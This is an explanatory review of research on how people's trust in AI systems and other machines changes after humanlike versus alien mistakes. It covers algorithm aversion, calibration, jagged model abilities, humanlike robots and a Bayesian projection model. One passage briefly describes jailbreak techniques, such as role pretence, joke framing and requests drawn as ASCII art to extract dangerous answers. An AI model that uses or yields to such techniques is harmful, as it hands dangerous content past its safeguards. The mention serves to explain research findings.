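# How human trust reacts to humanlike and alien mistakes by machines

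## Trust, reliance and what makes a mistake humanlike or alien

People who use an artificial intelligence (AI) system rarely know how it works. They see some of its mistakes and use them to decide how far to rely on it. Psychologists, economists and engineers study how people make that decision, including how the kind of mistake matters, rather than just the number. They want to know whether people lose less trust in a system after a mistake that a person might also have made than after one that no person would make, and, if so, whether people are right to react that way.

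ParentData.org, a parenting website created by the economist Emily Oster, has a chatbot named Dewey that answers each question with the closest match from a set of prepared answers, which the site's staff have checked. When the match is bad, the visitor gets a sound answer to a different question. When visitors asked which brand of car seat to buy, one reply explained whether to install the seat in the front or the back, and another discussed the best brand of baby food. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) took pairs of replies like these from Dewey's real conversations and found that the stranger ones reduced trust in the chatbot more, although parents had rated both kinds equally useless.

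The reply about installing the seat is a humanlike mistake, meaning one that a competent person could plausibly make on the same task. A shop assistant who heard only half the question might give that reply. The reply about baby food is an alien mistake, meaning one that almost no competent person would make.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is the expectation that a system will perform well, held by someone who has something to lose if it doesn't. This definition is close to the one in *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of how people deal with autopilots, factory controllers and similar machinery. They describe trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal in a situation that is uncertain and leaves the person vulnerable. Someone who loses nothing if a chatbot fails can expect it to perform well without trusting it in this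 sense.

Reliance is what a person does, such as following the system's output, using the system again or paying for it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, list the usual ways to measure trust and reliance. Researchers assess trust with questionnaires, and reliance by recording how often people follow the advice, how quickly they decide and how much they delegate. Many studies treat this behaviour as a sign of trust. Lee and See are more cautious, because people's workload and confidence in their own skill also affect what they do.

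A parent with a crying baby at three in the morning may give a chatbot 3 out of 7 for trust and follow its advice anyway, because nobody else is awake. Another parent may give it 6 out of 7 and never open it, having a sister who is a paediatrician. Lee and See mention industrial versions of the same thing: operators who trust an automatic system sometimes have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on is more trouble than it is worth. The parents in the Dewey experiment also did less than they had signed up for. Roughly 44 percent of them asked for a link to the chatbot, and only about 2 percent put a question to it in the next three weeks. (The researchers matched internet addresses, so they would have missed anyone who switched to another connection.)

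Calibration is the match between how much people trust a system and how reliable it is, overall and task by task. Lee and See describe cases of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. This was overreliance, which means following a system's output when it is wrong. Some paper mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

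A user's trust can match a machine's overall accuracy without matching its accuracy on each task. If a chatbot drafts letters correctly 98 percent of the time and does sums correctly 62 percent of the time, a user who brings it equal numbers of both and expects it to be right 80 percent of the time is correct about the average, but checks the letters too much and the sums too little. Lee and See use "specificity" for the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function of a machine rather than to the whole machine. Mistakes can help make trust specific because each one shows the user a place where the machine is weak. How much else the user should conclude from a mistake depends on whether the machine tends to fail where a person would.

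### Four ways for a mistake to be alien

The simplest way a mistake can seem alien is that the task was easy for people. Dreyfuss and Raux measure a task's difficulty by the share of people who fail it. They paid online participants to attempt 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test and counted the wrong answers. If 5 percent of people miss a problem and a chatbot misses it too, the chatbot has made an easy-task error. The measure's strength is that it is based on what people did, but it doesn't account for which wrong answer was given.

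A system that fails one easy task may only be weak. The puzzling pattern is jaggedness, in which a system fails tasks that people find easy and succeeds at tasks that they find hard. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out that people's abilities are uneven too, so they compare a model with the human pattern rather than with equal ability at every task. A model counts as smooth if it is better than people at everything by the same margin, or worse by the same margin. In their example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about two standard deviations above expert humans on a mathematics competition, but one standard deviation below the human average on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above the human average on both and was smoother. Two tests are far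 too few to describe a model, and the researchers use them only to illustrate the method.

A mistake can also be alien because the wrong answer is far from any sensible one. Dreyfuss and Raux asked a group of parents to read Dewey's failed replies and estimate, from 0 to 100 percent, the chance that a reasonable human would misunderstand the question in the same way. A separate group rated how useful each reply was, from 1 to 5. In their entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2024), where economists file plans for experiments, the researchers planned to collect 30 to 40 ratings of reasonableness for each conversation. They kept five of about 40 candidate pairs, choosing those in which both replies had the same median usefulness but very different reasonableness. The reasonableness ratings are less solid than a failure rate because they record what parents think other people would do, and nobody measured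 how often shop assistants actually confuse seat brands with seat positions.

The two measures can give different results. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) reports that language models and people often failed on the same trials of *digit span*, a memory test in which the subject repeats a string of digits, but got different digits wrong. The models' failures look human when judged by difficulty but not when judged by the content of the answer.

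*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes two more ways a mistake can be alien. The first is that it fits no pattern. People's mistakes cluster by topic, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get the next one wrong too. A system whose mistakes turn up in any subject fails in an alien way, though a user can notice this only after seeing several mistakes. The second is the absence of doubt. A person out of their depth in calculus will often say so, whereas a chatbot may state a falsehood as confidently as a fact. Confidence alone is weak evidence that a mistake is alien, since plenty of people are confidently wrong. It becomes strange when any listener can see that the statement is false.

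Whether a mistake seems humanlike or alien is separate from how much harm it does and how often it happens. Hospital staff count the instruments after an operation because competent surgeons sometimes leave one inside the patient, which is a grave mistake but a very human one. The baby food reply harmed nobody. Parents rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful, but its rare failures could still be bizarre.

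A system's humanlike appearance can change how people interpret its mistakes, but it does not affect whether a competent person could have made them. In a laboratory experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux gave an AI system a name and a typewriter effect for some participants and presented it to others as a plain black box, with the same success rates in both conditions. Studies reviewed by Li and colleagues show that even a recorded male or female voice is enough to make people apply stereotypes to a computer.

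### Hard cases

Language models became notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". The mistake is alien by difficulty, since any literate adult can count to three, but unremarkable by distance from the correct answer, since a careless person would also be off by one. Its cause has no human counterpart, because a model receives text as tokens, which are often several letters long, rather than letter by letter. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked eight open-weight models (which anyone can download) for the number of characters in a word. With extended reasoning switched off, the models were right for 97.7 percent of English words that fit into a single token and for 46.2 percent of words that took six or more. They found random strings of letters easier than real words, which one would not expect of a person.

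So a failure can be alien and still follow a rule. The rule does not help most users, because they never see the tokens. Testing a model on the well-known strawberry question does not help them either. According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), the most advanced models of late 2025 answered that question correctly when asked it directly, but could still fail on slight variations, such as a misspelling with an extra r.

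In another notorious reply, a chatbot advised putting glue on pizza. This mistake is alien by difficulty, because every cook knows better, and by distance, because no sensible answer is close to it, even though glue does make things stick. Advice to serve the chicken on the pizza half raw would be more dangerous but less surprising, because people sometimes undercook chicken.

A mistake can be alien but predictable, even if alien mistakes by chatbots are often unpredictable. Some pocket calculators, given 1 divided by 3 and then multiplied by 3, display 0.9999999. A person who understands fractions would not write that. But the error is tiny, the calculator makes it every time, and a user who has seen it once knows when to expect it again. This makes it a legible failure, meaning one that the user can notice, understand and use to predict further failures.

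Experts can make absurd mistakes when they are tired. For example, an accountant working at two in the morning might enter a client's telephone number as the client's income. A rater who saw only the figure might say that no reasonable person would produce it, but a rater who knew that the two numbers sat on adjacent lines would say that a reasonable person could. Under the definition, a mistake is humanlike if a competent person could plausibly make it on the same task. People do work tired, so this mistake is humanlike, even when it is made by a computer program, which does not get tired. Schneier and Sanders observe that people rarely make mistakes without such an explanation, and that those mistakes often point to a more serious problem.

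Sensitivity to wording is a humanlike failing, though it can look alien at first when a user rephrases a question slightly and gets a different answer. Survey researchers have long known that people's answers also change with wording. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people with 46 open-weight models on pairs of everyday reasoning questions that differed only in context or framing, and found similar inconsistencies in both. The failing may seem stranger in a chatbot because users can ask it the same question several times in a row, which they rarely do with a colleague.

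The mistake that is hardest to classify as humanlike or alien comes from a question that spread online in early 2026. It asks whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, an article by Wunderlich for the software company Opper, reports that 42 of the 53 models answered "walk" on a single run, mostly on the ground that 50 metres is a short distance. Many people make the same mistake, even though it seems perfectly alien. When the company had the question put to 10,000 people, only 71.5 percent chose "drive".

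If the share of people who make a mistake determines whether it is alien, walking to the car wash is not an alien mistake. Two objections to this conclusion have some force. The respondents had two buttons and no particular reason to think, so some of their wrong answers may be careless clicks, which a competent person would not make when the answer mattered. The models also gave paragraphs of argument about fuel efficiency with their wrong answers, which makes those answers odder than a click. Still, Wunderlich had expected people to score much higher, and most readers probably would have too. Much of the talk about strange AI mistakes rests on intuition about what everyone finds easy, which is a poor substitute for asking them.

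### How AI mistakes differ from human ones

In a January 2025 article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Schneier and Sanders argue that AI mistakes differ from human ones in their weirdness, not their frequency or severity. Human mistakes tend to come in clusters, at the edge of a person's knowledge, more often when the person is tired or distracted, and with some admission of ignorance. People know roughly when and where others will slip, so casinos rotate their dealers and publishers hire copyeditors. A language model, in their account, errs at seemingly random times. It might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and it is just as confident when it is wrong. A company that wants a model's help with a business plan therefore has to worry that the model will make basic errors about what money is.

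They concede that some of the models' mistakes resemble human ones. Besides being sensitive to wording, models tend to fall back on words that were common in their training data, guessing "America" when the right answer is a more obscure place. This resembles the availability heuristic, the human tendency to go with whatever comes to mind first. Some models retrieve facts from the middle of a long document less well than facts from the beginning or the end, as people perhaps do. Many tricks for getting a model to break its rules would also work on a person, such as pretending to be someone else or passing the request off as a joke. But researchers also got models to answer dangerous questions by drawing the words as pictures made of typed characters, which would not work on a person.

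Models have changed a great deal since January 2025, and some claims about them have held up better than others. The claim that models fail where people would not has held up, at least on requests designed to make them fail. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that are impossible for an obvious reason and hid the reason among numbers. Some involve carrying water in a slotted spoon, and others involve lighting a lighter 50 metres under water. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, noticed the problem and declined to carry on in 54.8 percent of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5 percent. The researchers kept the requests that made a model fail, so these figures do not describe everyday use. They also did not give the requests to people, which is a real gap given the car wash result. When they removed the misleading task and asked about the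 underlying fact, models that had gone along with an impossible request could often supply it, much as people can after falling for a trick question.

The best models are now less confident when they are wrong, at least when asked for a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state the probability that each answer was right. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Always guessing among four options and stating 25 percent gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103. The one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, though one person is a weak baseline. Five of the 15 models scored worse than guessing, including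 Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller and newer model than several of the others, which scored 0.367.

A model's stated confidence can also be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that, in models that answer without extended reasoning, stated confidence predicts whether the model will commit to an answer or abstain better than it predicts whether the answer is right. For one such model, Gemma 3 27B, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers to factual questions only slightly better than chance. Most users never ask for a probability and instead see the tone of the reply, which these scores don't measure.

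The claim that machine mistakes are random is the hardest to defend. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, compared the wrong answers of people and two open-weight models on the ARC puzzles, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. They started from a short computer program that solves the puzzle, had a language model propose changes to a few lines, and kept a changed program only if it exactly reproduced a wrong answer given by a person or a model. This worked for 49 percent of the human errors they considered and for 52 to 63 percent of the machine errors, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. Many errors in both groups were therefore near misses. The most common type of error was also the same in both groups. The solver applies the right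 operation but bases it on the wrong feature, for instance recolouring the rightmost shape when the rule concerns the rarest one.

For the two model configurations that were more accurate than people, a classifier could not reliably tell from the altered programs whether a person or a machine had made the error. It did better with the weaker configurations. However, the comparison covers only errors that lie a few edits away from the right rule. No program reproduced around half of the errors, and any truly bizarre ones would probably be in that half.

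In the same data, people and models tended to fail on different puzzles, which supports Schneier and Sanders. Human and model success rates on each puzzle correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34, while the models' rates correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. A strong model may give a wrong answer that resembles a person's, but on a puzzle that most people solve. This is the reverse of the pattern in the digit-span test.

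In three studies, language models' mistakes clustered by error pattern or by features of the input, rather than by topics such as calculus or geography. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reports that in one specialised programming language, three error patterns per model, out of about 27, accounted on average for 48.6 percent of the errors its filters caught. For one small model, a single family of unsupported commands made up 35 percent. Wu and colleagues found that models fell for impossible requests more often as the number of irrelevant figures went up, and Larni and colleagues found that errors rose with the number of tokens in a word. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* takes a statistical method that examiners use to detect bias between groups of pupils and adapts it to pick out exam questions that are unusually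 hard or easy for chatbots compared with human learners. Subject experts then work out what those questions have in common. An ordinary user has only the subject of the question to go by, which does not show how many tokens a word takes up.

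## Whether people judge a machine more harshly than a person for the same mistake

Both of Dewey's failed replies came from a chatbot, so comparing them cannot show whether parents would have forgiven a person more readily. To find that out, researchers have to keep the mistake the same and vary who makes it. If people judge a machine more harshly than a person for every mistake, some of the trust that a chatbot loses after a bizarre reply is lost because it is a machine.

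### Forecasts by people and by a formula

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined that term for the tendency to choose a less accurate human over an algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm err. In their opening example, a driver who tries a different route to beat the traffic and arrives late usually dismisses the mistake. If a satnav suggested the same route, the driver may be reluctant to use it again.

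The researchers tested this in five studies in which people could earn money from either a person's predictions or a statistical model's. In the first, 361 people at a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They saw eight facts about each of several real past applicants, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted the percentile at which the applicant had finished among classmates. The researchers told them that "thoughtful analysts" had built a model to make the same predictions from the same facts.

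The control group went straight to the paid round. The other three groups first went through 15 practice applicants and learned the true result after each one. The "human" group made their own forecasts, the "model" group watched the model's, and the "model-and-human" group did both. Before the paid round, all participants chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for the whole round. They then made ten forecasts, and the researchers paid a dollar for each counted forecast that fell within 5 percentiles of the truth. Collins, in *An example data analysis*, reran the analysis on the original data and gives the number in each group who chose the model. The confidence ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, come from the original paper.

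| Group | Forecasts seen in practice | Chose the model | Confidence in the model | Confidence in own forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 59 of 91 (65%) | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Human | Their own | 57 of 90 (63%) | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| Model | The model's | 23 of 90 (26%) | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Model-and-human | Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Watching the model make forecasts reduced the share of people who chose it from about 64 percent to 24 percent, while people who had seen only their own errors were about as willing as the control group to rely on their own forecasts. In the paid round, the model missed by 22 percentiles on average and the participants by 27, so the model's forecasts would have earned $1.78, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own. About a third of the people who saw both sets of forecasts had done at least as well as the model during practice, which gave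 them some reason to choose their own. But people who had seen the model outperform them also chose it less often than people who had never seen its forecasts.

The later studies varied the task, the payment and the human forecaster. In Study 2, all 206 participants saw both sets of forecasts, and the aversion appeared under three different payment rules. It was strongest when a forecast only had to be within 20 percentiles to earn payment, apparently because the easier target made people more confident. In Studies 3a and 3b, 410 and 1,036 people online estimated the rank of American states by number of departing airline passengers. Their forecasts were nearly twice as far off as the model's. Seeing the model's forecasts still made people less likely to choose it, but the effect was much smaller than in the business school task. In Study 3a, it was not statistically significant among those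 who had seen the model do better. The researchers ran 3b as a larger repeat because some similar studies before 3a had given weaker results. In Study 4, 354 people chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in the first study, and they were again less likely to choose the model after seeing its forecasts.

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. The humans' mistakes were in fact larger, which makes the asymmetry more striking. A more serious problem is that in every study except the last, the human making the mistakes was the participant. People have a lifetime of evidence about their own judgement, so 15 bad guesses about business students add little to it.

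Study 4 avoids this problem, and its drops in confidence were more similar for the model and the stranger. Watching the model reduced confidence in it from 3.30 to 2.86, and watching the stranger reduced confidence in the stranger from 3.11 to 2.79. With only about 90 people in each group, the difference between these drops could easily be chance. The bets in Study 4 are better evidence of a double standard. Seeing the model's misses made people less likely to bet on it, but seeing the stranger's misses did not make them significantly less likely to bet on the stranger.

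### Whether the loss of confidence was justified

Participants began by greatly overestimating both the model and themselves. In Study 3b, people who had seen no forecasts thought the model would get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. They expected to get 17 right themselves and got about 2. People who had watched the model lowered their estimate for it to about 15, still far too high. In the first study, the control group thought the model would be within 5 percentiles of the correct answer 47 percent of the time, while people who had watched it said 28 percent. The true figure, inferred from the model's average earnings, was about 18 percent. Losing confidence in the model therefore made people's trust better calibrated.

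The participants went wrong in comparing the model with the human. Someone who sees a decent model miss repeatedly has learned that the task is hard, and should expect less of every forecaster, including themselves. Participants who had watched only the model seem not to have made that inference. They estimated their own hit rate at 33 percent, above the model's 28 percent.

Among the people who had watched both, reliance on the model fell further than trust in it did. On average, they estimated that the model's forecasts would be within 5 percentiles 37 percent of the time and their own 32 percent of the time, yet fewer than a quarter of them bet on the model. They gave these estimates after choosing, so they may have thought otherwise when they chose. But across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human.

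None of the mistakes in these studies was bizarre. The model's typical miss was like predicting the 61st percentile for a student who finished at the 84th, and anyone might have made the same guess. The studies therefore show that people's reactions can depend on who made a mistake even when the mistake itself doesn't reveal whether it came from a person or a model. They leave open whether people would lose more trust in the model after a bizarre mistake. In every study where they were asked, participants rated the model better than the human at avoiding obvious mistakes. A chatbot that answers a question about car seats by talking about baby food would contradict that belief in a way that a poor forecast does not.

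### One piece of bad advice

The forecasting studies can't isolate the effect of a single mistake, because each participant saw a run of 10 or 15 forecasts, good and bad together. Prahl and Van Swol (2017) came closer in *Understanding algorithm aversion*. They had 160 undergraduates make forecasts for scheduling hospital operating rooms, an unfamiliar task. Each student got advice from either a computer system they described as advanced or a person who specialised in running operating rooms. About halfway through the 14 trials, the adviser gave bad advice.

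The students reported equal trust in the two advisers at the start. According to Quartz, which covered the experiment before its publication, use of the computer's advice fell from 70 percent to less than 45 percent after the error, while use of the human's fell by only about 5 percent. This is the cleanest evidence for a double standard, because both advisers made the same error. It supports a double standard only after bad advice, however, since Prahl and Van Swol did not find that people used human advice more in general.

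Prahl's dissertation, *Mortal Versus Machine* (2018), examined what happens when an adviser is replaced, as many workplaces now do. Participants made ten forecasts with one adviser and ten more with a replacement, either of which could be human or automated. At first, they used an automated replacement more if it had taken over from a human than if it had taken over from another machine. After bad advice, they used the one that had replaced a human less. They also rated its advice as lower in quality. Prahl's explanation is that a human predecessor sharpens the contrast, because people go from an adviser they expected to make mistakes to one they expect not to.

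Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021), in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, studied third parties, who had no decision of their own to make and only read short scenarios in which either an algorithm or a person made an error. Participants found the algorithm's error less acceptable and felt worse about it, but blamed the algorithm less than they blamed the person. Blame and trust can evidently change independently, which helps to explain some of the contrary findings below.

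### Why a machine might lose more

One proposed cause is the *perfect automation schema*, the expectation that machines do not err. In the account given by Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024) in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, people often meet a stranger with some suspicion, and their trust grows as they watch how the stranger behaves, until it can survive an occasional lapse. They start with almost complete trust in a machine, because they assume that its makers designed it to do the job and that it can. The first error contradicts that assumption. Better performance can then win back some trust, but not the original blind faith. The paper's example is people who trusted ChatGPT's output until they learned that it had made up references.

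The forecasting data support part of this account. People who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get 61 percent of the states exactly right and themselves 33 percent, so the same mistakes would fall further short of their expectations for the model. Other results fit less well. Prahl and Van Swol's students trusted the computer and the specialist equally before the bad advice, although a belief in flawless machines should have made them trust the computer more. In Study 3a, Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants how the model had done compared with their expectations. Those who had watched it were hardly disappointed, giving average answers of 2.99 and 3.11 on a scale with a midpoint of 3.

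A rival explanation is that people see a machine's errors as permanent. Candrian and Scherer (2023), in *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures*, base this explanation on attribution theory, which describes how people explain events. People expect a failure to happen again if they attribute it to a stable cause, but not if they attribute it to a temporary one, such as a bad night's sleep. They tend to think of a computer program as fixed and of a person as able to learn. Across three studies, participants reacted less negatively to an error when the researchers described the system as "AI" that learns than when they described it as an "algorithm" that follows rules. Participants also saw the AI's error as less permanent.

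The forecasting participants also rated humans clearly better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. They were right that the model would not improve, but the humans didn't improve either. In the first study, people who made forecasts alongside the model during practice missed by an average of 26.7 percentiles, and participants as a whole missed by an average of 26.6 in the paid round.

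Both explanations may be true, but they lead to different predictions about chatbots. If people judge machines more harshly because they expect perfection, the penalty should shrink as they get used to chatbots that make things up. If they do so because they believe a machine's mistakes are permanent, the penalty could grow for users who see the same chatbot repeat a mistake and shrink for those who see a new version get it right.

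### Findings in the machine's favour

People sometimes prefer a machine. Algorithm appreciation means giving more weight to advice because it comes from an algorithm, and it can occur in the same experiment as its apparent opposite, algorithm aversion. In the first forecasting study, nearly two thirds of the control group preferred a model they had never seen to their own judgement. Prahl's review of earlier research likewise found that studies of automation in areas such as baggage screening tended to show more trust in automated advisers than in human ones, especially in the first few trials. People may well appreciate algorithms until they see one make a mistake.

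He also suggests that people may prefer a machine for detection, where something is or isn't in the picture, and a person for forecasting, where nobody can know the answer yet. If so, the results from business students and airline passengers may overstate how much people hold errors against machines on other tasks.

Marketing research more directly challenges the idea that people judge machines more harshly. In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021) found that people respond less negatively to a brand after an error that harms customers if an algorithm, rather than a person, made the error. *Sorry, Siri*, an article from Srinivasan's business school, Texas McCombs, reports that the research included 10 studies and 2,999 people. For one of these studies, the researchers made up an investment firm and described an expensive error at it. On a scale from 0 to 7, participants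 rated the firm 4.55 when an algorithm had made the mistake and 3.63 when a person had.

The researchers explain this by how much of a mind people see in whatever made the mistake. If people think a program has no mind, they assume it doesn't know what it is doing and hold the company less responsible. When the program was named "Charles", the firm's score was 0.51 lower than with a nameless algorithm, and participants gave less to an unrelated hunger charity, $1.60 instead of $2.05. The advantage also shrank for algorithms that learn and for errors in subjective or interactive tasks, according to the American Marketing Association's *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021). A chatbot with a name meets nearly all of these conditions, so a company that runs one probably shouldn't expect much leniency.

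These results are compatible with the forecasting studies because participants rated a company and did not have to decide whether to use the algorithm again. Someone who loses a coin in a parking machine may switch to another machine without blaming the first. Renier and colleagues found both reactions in the same people.

The difference also helps explain an apparent conflict over systems that learn. After an error, Candrian and Scherer's participants were more willing to trust a system that could learn than one that could not, while Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi's judged the brand more harshly when its system could learn. The ability to learn gives people a reason to keep using a system, since it may do better next time, but also a reason to blame whoever deployed it, since the system seems more like something that should have known better.

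### Machines that look or act human

If people are more patient with other people than with machines, they might also be more patient with a machine that seems human. De Visser, Monfort and colleagues tested this in three experiments in *Almost Human* (2016). Participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust fell less when the adviser was more humanlike, which the researchers call greater trust resilience, and the difference was larger when participants were more uncertain. When the advisers tried to repair trust in a humanlike way, these differences largely disappeared.

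The researchers treat resilience as an advantage, but in this design it was partly a failure of calibration. Resilient trust helps when a good system briefly performs badly, but these advisers got steadily worse. A participant who trusted the avatar for longer therefore had a less accurate view of their adviser than one who gave up on the computer.

The effect has not held up well in later work. *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* describes a replication in which 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with help from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. Each adviser's accuracy fell in steps from 100 percent to zero. The decline in trust varied between advisers, but there was little evidence that trust was resilient for any of them. *Trust violations due to error or choice* describes another experiment, in which a virtual human or a robot led participants along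 a route and failed to protect them from a hazard. The change in participants' trust did not depend on which partner they had.

*Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, July 2026) suggested that humanlike behaviour can worsen people's reactions to a robot's mistakes. The researchers, who again included de Visser, had 50 people talk face to face with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, all 50 were men, and a hidden operator controlled the robot from a script. For half of them Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh", while for the other half it said the same things without moving.

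Each man had three sessions with Pepper, which made errors only in the third. In one task he chose the most useful of three items for a desert island, and Pepper argued for one he had not picked. In another he ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's critique and could then change his ranking. During the third session Pepper made irrelevant remarks, defended its suggestions with illogical reasons, interrupted him, and asked him to repeat himself.

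Pepper's influence, meaning how often the men changed a decision to match its suggestion, fell by more than half. Reported trust dropped sharply for both versions of the robot. With the expressive version, two regions at the front of the brain that people use to make sense of others became more active and worked more closely together. This closer coordination went with higher levels of oxytocin, a hormone usually associated with bonding. Higher oxytocin went with lower trust, which in turn went with less influence. None of this appeared with the motionless robot. The researchers think the men took the expressive robot's errors as bad behaviour and the motionless robot's as a malfunction.

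This evidence is weaker than the headlines suggested. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) report in the text of *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* that errors damaged trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive. The case for a special penalty rests mostly on a chain from brain to hormone to trust, found in exploratory analyses of about 25 men per group. A check with the sessions in a different order gave only slight support for the pattern. The study also had no human partner who made the same errors, so it can't show whether Pepper fared worse than a rude person would have.

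The two studies would be compatible if a humanlike manner excuses some failures and aggravates others. In the 2016 experiments, the advisers gradually became inaccurate. People expect other people to get things wrong, so a human face may make a wrong answer easier to accept. Pepper suddenly broke the rules of conversation after two good sessions. People know they shouldn't interrupt, and a robot that nods and makes eye contact appears to know this too. On this view, an expressive Pepper should keep more trust than a motionless one if it stays polite while its advice slowly gets worse, but lose more if it starts interrupting. The result for "Charles" fits this view, since a name gave people someone to blame.

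An experiment to test this would need to vary the adviser's appearance and the kind of mistake separately, include a real person among the advisers, and measure both trust and reliance before and after the mistake. Pepper's script combined interrupting, which is a humanlike mistake, with irrelevant remarks and absurd arguments for survival items, which are closer to alien ones. The experiment would also need to separate these. For example, one group could meet a robot that interrupts them with sound advice, while another group meets one that waits its turn and then recommends something ridiculous.

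## Why a strange mistake is read as a sign of low ability

An employer will probably ignore a misspelling of a rare chemical's name in a job application, but may start to doubt the rest of the form if the applicant has misspelled the name of their own street. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people judge AI systems in the same way. They call this *human projection*, which means assuming that whatever is hard, easy or similar for people is also hard, easy or similar for an AI system. Someone who reasons this way will lose more trust in a chatbot after an alien mistake than after a humanlike one, even if they have no general bias against machines.

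### One scale for ability and one for difficulty

In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, a user wants to predict how an agent, either a person or an AI system, will do on many tasks. Keeping a separate record for each task would be too much work, so the user gives the agent a single ability score and each task a difficulty score. More able agents do at least as well as less able ones on every task, and every agent does worse as tasks get harder. The model also assumes that a success is stronger evidence of high ability if the task was hard, and that a failure is stronger evidence of low ability if the task was easy. Examiners use models of this kind, called item response theory, to turn a pupil's answers into a score.

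Projection comes in because the user knows how hard a task is for people but not how hard it is for the AI system, and fills the gap with the human figure:

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × AI difficulty

λ (lambda) runs from 0, for a user who knows how hard each task is for the system, to 1, for a user who assumes each task is as hard for the system as for a person. Suppose counting the letters in a word has a difficulty of 5 out of 100 for people and 60 for a chatbot. A user with a λ of 0.8 will rate the task's difficulty at 16 and think badly of a chatbot that fails it.

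Dreyfuss and Raux derive the formula from a simple account of learning. The user starts with a guess centred on how hard tasks are for humans, then gets a noisy impression of how hard they really are for the AI system. The user averages the two, giving more weight to the more precise one. λ is the variance of the noise divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the starting guess. It is therefore high for someone who has barely used the system, and it should fall as they learn where the system struggles.

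Assuming that a machine has one overall level of ability is separate from assuming that it finds the same tasks hard as people do. A user might know that chatbots are bad at counting letters and still give each chatbot a single ability score. Another user might expect chatbots to find the same things hard as people do, but rate their spelling and legal skills separately. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) supports the idea that people make the first assumption. Its participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that those abilities were not.

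People also project their own choices onto AI, not just their sense of what is difficult. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants guessed what generative AI would choose in a series of decision problems, and their guesses leaned towards their own choices. When 300 other participants guessed what people would choose, their guesses leaned towards their own choices to a similar degree but were much more accurate on average, so assuming that others are like oneself evidently works better when the others are human.

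### Why failing an easy task is stronger evidence

Suppose that the chance of success follows a logistic curve, as it does in many models of school tests. An agent with ability θ then fails a task of difficulty δ with probability 1 / (1 + e^(θ − δ)). Let a strong agent have ability S and a weak one ability W. After seeing a failure, a user who follows Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the agent is weak by the following ratio:

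weak agent's failure rate / strong agent's failure rate = (1 + e^(S − δ)) / (1 + e^(W − δ))

On a very easy task, δ is far below both abilities, so the 1s hardly matter and the ratio is close to e^(S − W). On a very hard task, both exponentials approach zero and the ratio approaches 1. If the two abilities differ by 2, the ratio falls from about 7.4 towards 1 as the task gets harder. Failing an easy task is therefore stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one, because a strong agent hardly ever fails the easiest tasks, while nearly everyone fails the hardest.

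The second version of Dreyfuss and Raux's paper, from February 2025, states this condition backwards. It says that the strong agent's failure rate, as a fraction of the weak agent's, falls as tasks get harder, which would make failing a hard task stronger evidence of low ability than failing an easy one. Under the logistic model the fraction rises, from about 0.14 towards 1 in the case above. This looks like a writing error rather than a flaw in the theory, because the prediction the researchers test has the right direction. They wrote out the proof only for successes and called the proof for failures symmetric.

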